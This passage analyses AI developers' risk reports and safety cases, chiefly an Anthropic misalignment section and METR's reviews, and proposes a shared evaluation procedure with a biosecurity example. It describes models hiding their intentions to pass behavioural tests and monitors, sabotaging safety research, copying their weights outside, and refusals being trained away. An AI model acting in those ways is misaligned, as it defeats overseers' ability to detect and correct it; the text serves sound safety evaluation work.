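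Developers already publish something like these profiles. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons separately. According to a commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. A single overall rating of "low" could have hidden both changes.

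A profile can still leave out a whole threat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't one of the main threat models, even if they are less likely to be catastrophic. Separate ratings can also make related threats look unrelated. For example, if someone stole a model's weights, the risks from weapons and cyberattacks would rise together.

### A safety case and its reviewers

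A safety case can show such connections because it sets out the whole argument. Anthropic practised making one with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of its models taking harmful actions on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more elaborate. It divides the danger into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind,

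risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that defences fail to prevent

Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning about a plan without writing any of it down.
2. Known misalignment causes little expected harm.
3. Severe, unknown misalignment that affects behaviour broadly is very unlikely.
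4. Unknown misalignment limited to particular contexts causes little expected harm.
5. Defences would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from broad, unknown misalignment.
7. The list of ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe is good enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

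The kinds of evidence vary widely. For the third claim, Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. For the claims about defences, it relies on monitoring, isolated computing environments and code review.

Much of this rests on the first claim, because several others fail if the models do have strong covert capabilities, as Mowshowitz points out and Anthropic concedes. As in the earlier example of two tests, a model that can hide its intentions might get through both the behavioural tests and the monitoring. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model passed the tests, and monitoring misses 10% of dangerous behaviour overall. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance that both fail. But if a model that fooled the tests would also fool the monitors 80% of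 the time, the correct figure is 0.8%. Mowshowitz rejects the sixth claim for this reason. Broad misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection, so the defences probably aren't working well against it.

Mowshowitz also disputes the seventh claim. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying a model's weights to an outside computer, and explains why each is unlikely. Because Anthropic prepared for these eight, its success against them is weak evidence about routes it did not list. A developer could get stronger evidence by asking outsiders to propose new routes after it has designed its defences.

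The claims in Anthropic's argument pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic gave a final rating of "low" because of the remaining uncertainty.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

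A reader can, without contradiction, agree with Anthropic's conclusion and learn almost nothing from its argument. If Anthropic would probably have written much the same report about more dangerous models, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader who initially put the probability of high risk at 5%, and gave the report a ratio of 0.9, would finish at about 4.5%.

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) reached a similar split verdict on an earlier report. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. The flaws it found included a staff survey summary that counted one missing answer as a "no".

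Agreement that depends on limited capability won't last as models improve. With the same safeguards and monitoring evidence, METR could reach the opposite conclusion about a much more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's judgement was better informed because of its greater access, but the redactions meant that readers had to take more of it on trust.

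Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that plans for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" safety are premature, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but it is hard to say what observation would refute a claim that a catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be prevented, so Cotra's criticism still applies. Developers could partly address it by stating, for each claim, a test result that would make them withdraw it.

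### A procedure that evaluators could share

The following procedure combines the four methods and is not an established standard. It uses one common test for comparison and separate tests for each decision.

1. All evaluators run the same core test on the same version of the product, with the same judge, settings and number of tries.
2. For each threat model, they write down the attacker or the AI behaviour they are worried about, the access involved, and the results that would change the decision.
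3. They choose extra tests for each threat model. A cheap test can trigger a costly one, but it can clear a system only if evaluators have shown that it catches systems they know to be unsafe.
4. They list anything that could make several tests fail together, such as a shared judge, and add at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on it.
5. They publish the core result and the result for each threat model separately, without averaging them. A reviewer then says whether the conclusion seems right and, as a separate matter, whether the evidence supports it.

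Suppose a developer has a model with strong knowledge of biology and has to decide whether to offer it in a chat service and whether to publish its weights. Two evaluators begin with a core test like the one in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which scores a model both on refusing hazardous requests and on answering legitimate ones. One evaluator finds that the model refuses 96% of the hazardous requests, and the other finds 95%. If one had found 80%, they would have looked for a difference in their set-ups before paying for further tests.

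The first evaluator considers a novice with a chat account. Both evaluators regard the core result as a pass, and a red-team campaign also fails to get harmful help from the chat product. Assume that these two tests have the same pass rates as the pair at the start of this section, and that the evaluators again begin with a 20% belief that the product is unsafe. Multiplying the results would lower that belief to 1.2%. But in step 4 the evaluator finds that both tests used the same automated judge. If there is a 30% chance that this judge overlooks the kind of harmful answer an unsafe product would give, the correct figure is 7.7%. The evaluator therefore pays biologists to read the answers. If they find nothing harmful, the figure moves back towards 1.2%.

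The second evaluator considers a skilled group that has the weights. The core result doesn't change the 20% here, because the group could train the refusals away. The evaluator fine-tunes the model and finds that it solves laboratory problems that no other open model can, which is a clear reason not to publish the weights.

An index that scored the core test at 95, the red teaming at 100 and the fine-tuning test at 30 would average 75, which would not help decide whether to offer the chat service or whether to release the weights. Reported separately, the results support offering the chat service and keeping the weights private.

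The example also exposes a weakness in the procedure. Thieves could steal the weights even if the developer never publishes them, so the second evaluator's finding matters for the chat service too. Because neither evaluator tested the developer's security, the developer would need a short safety case that connects the two results by arguing, with evidence, that the weights are secure.
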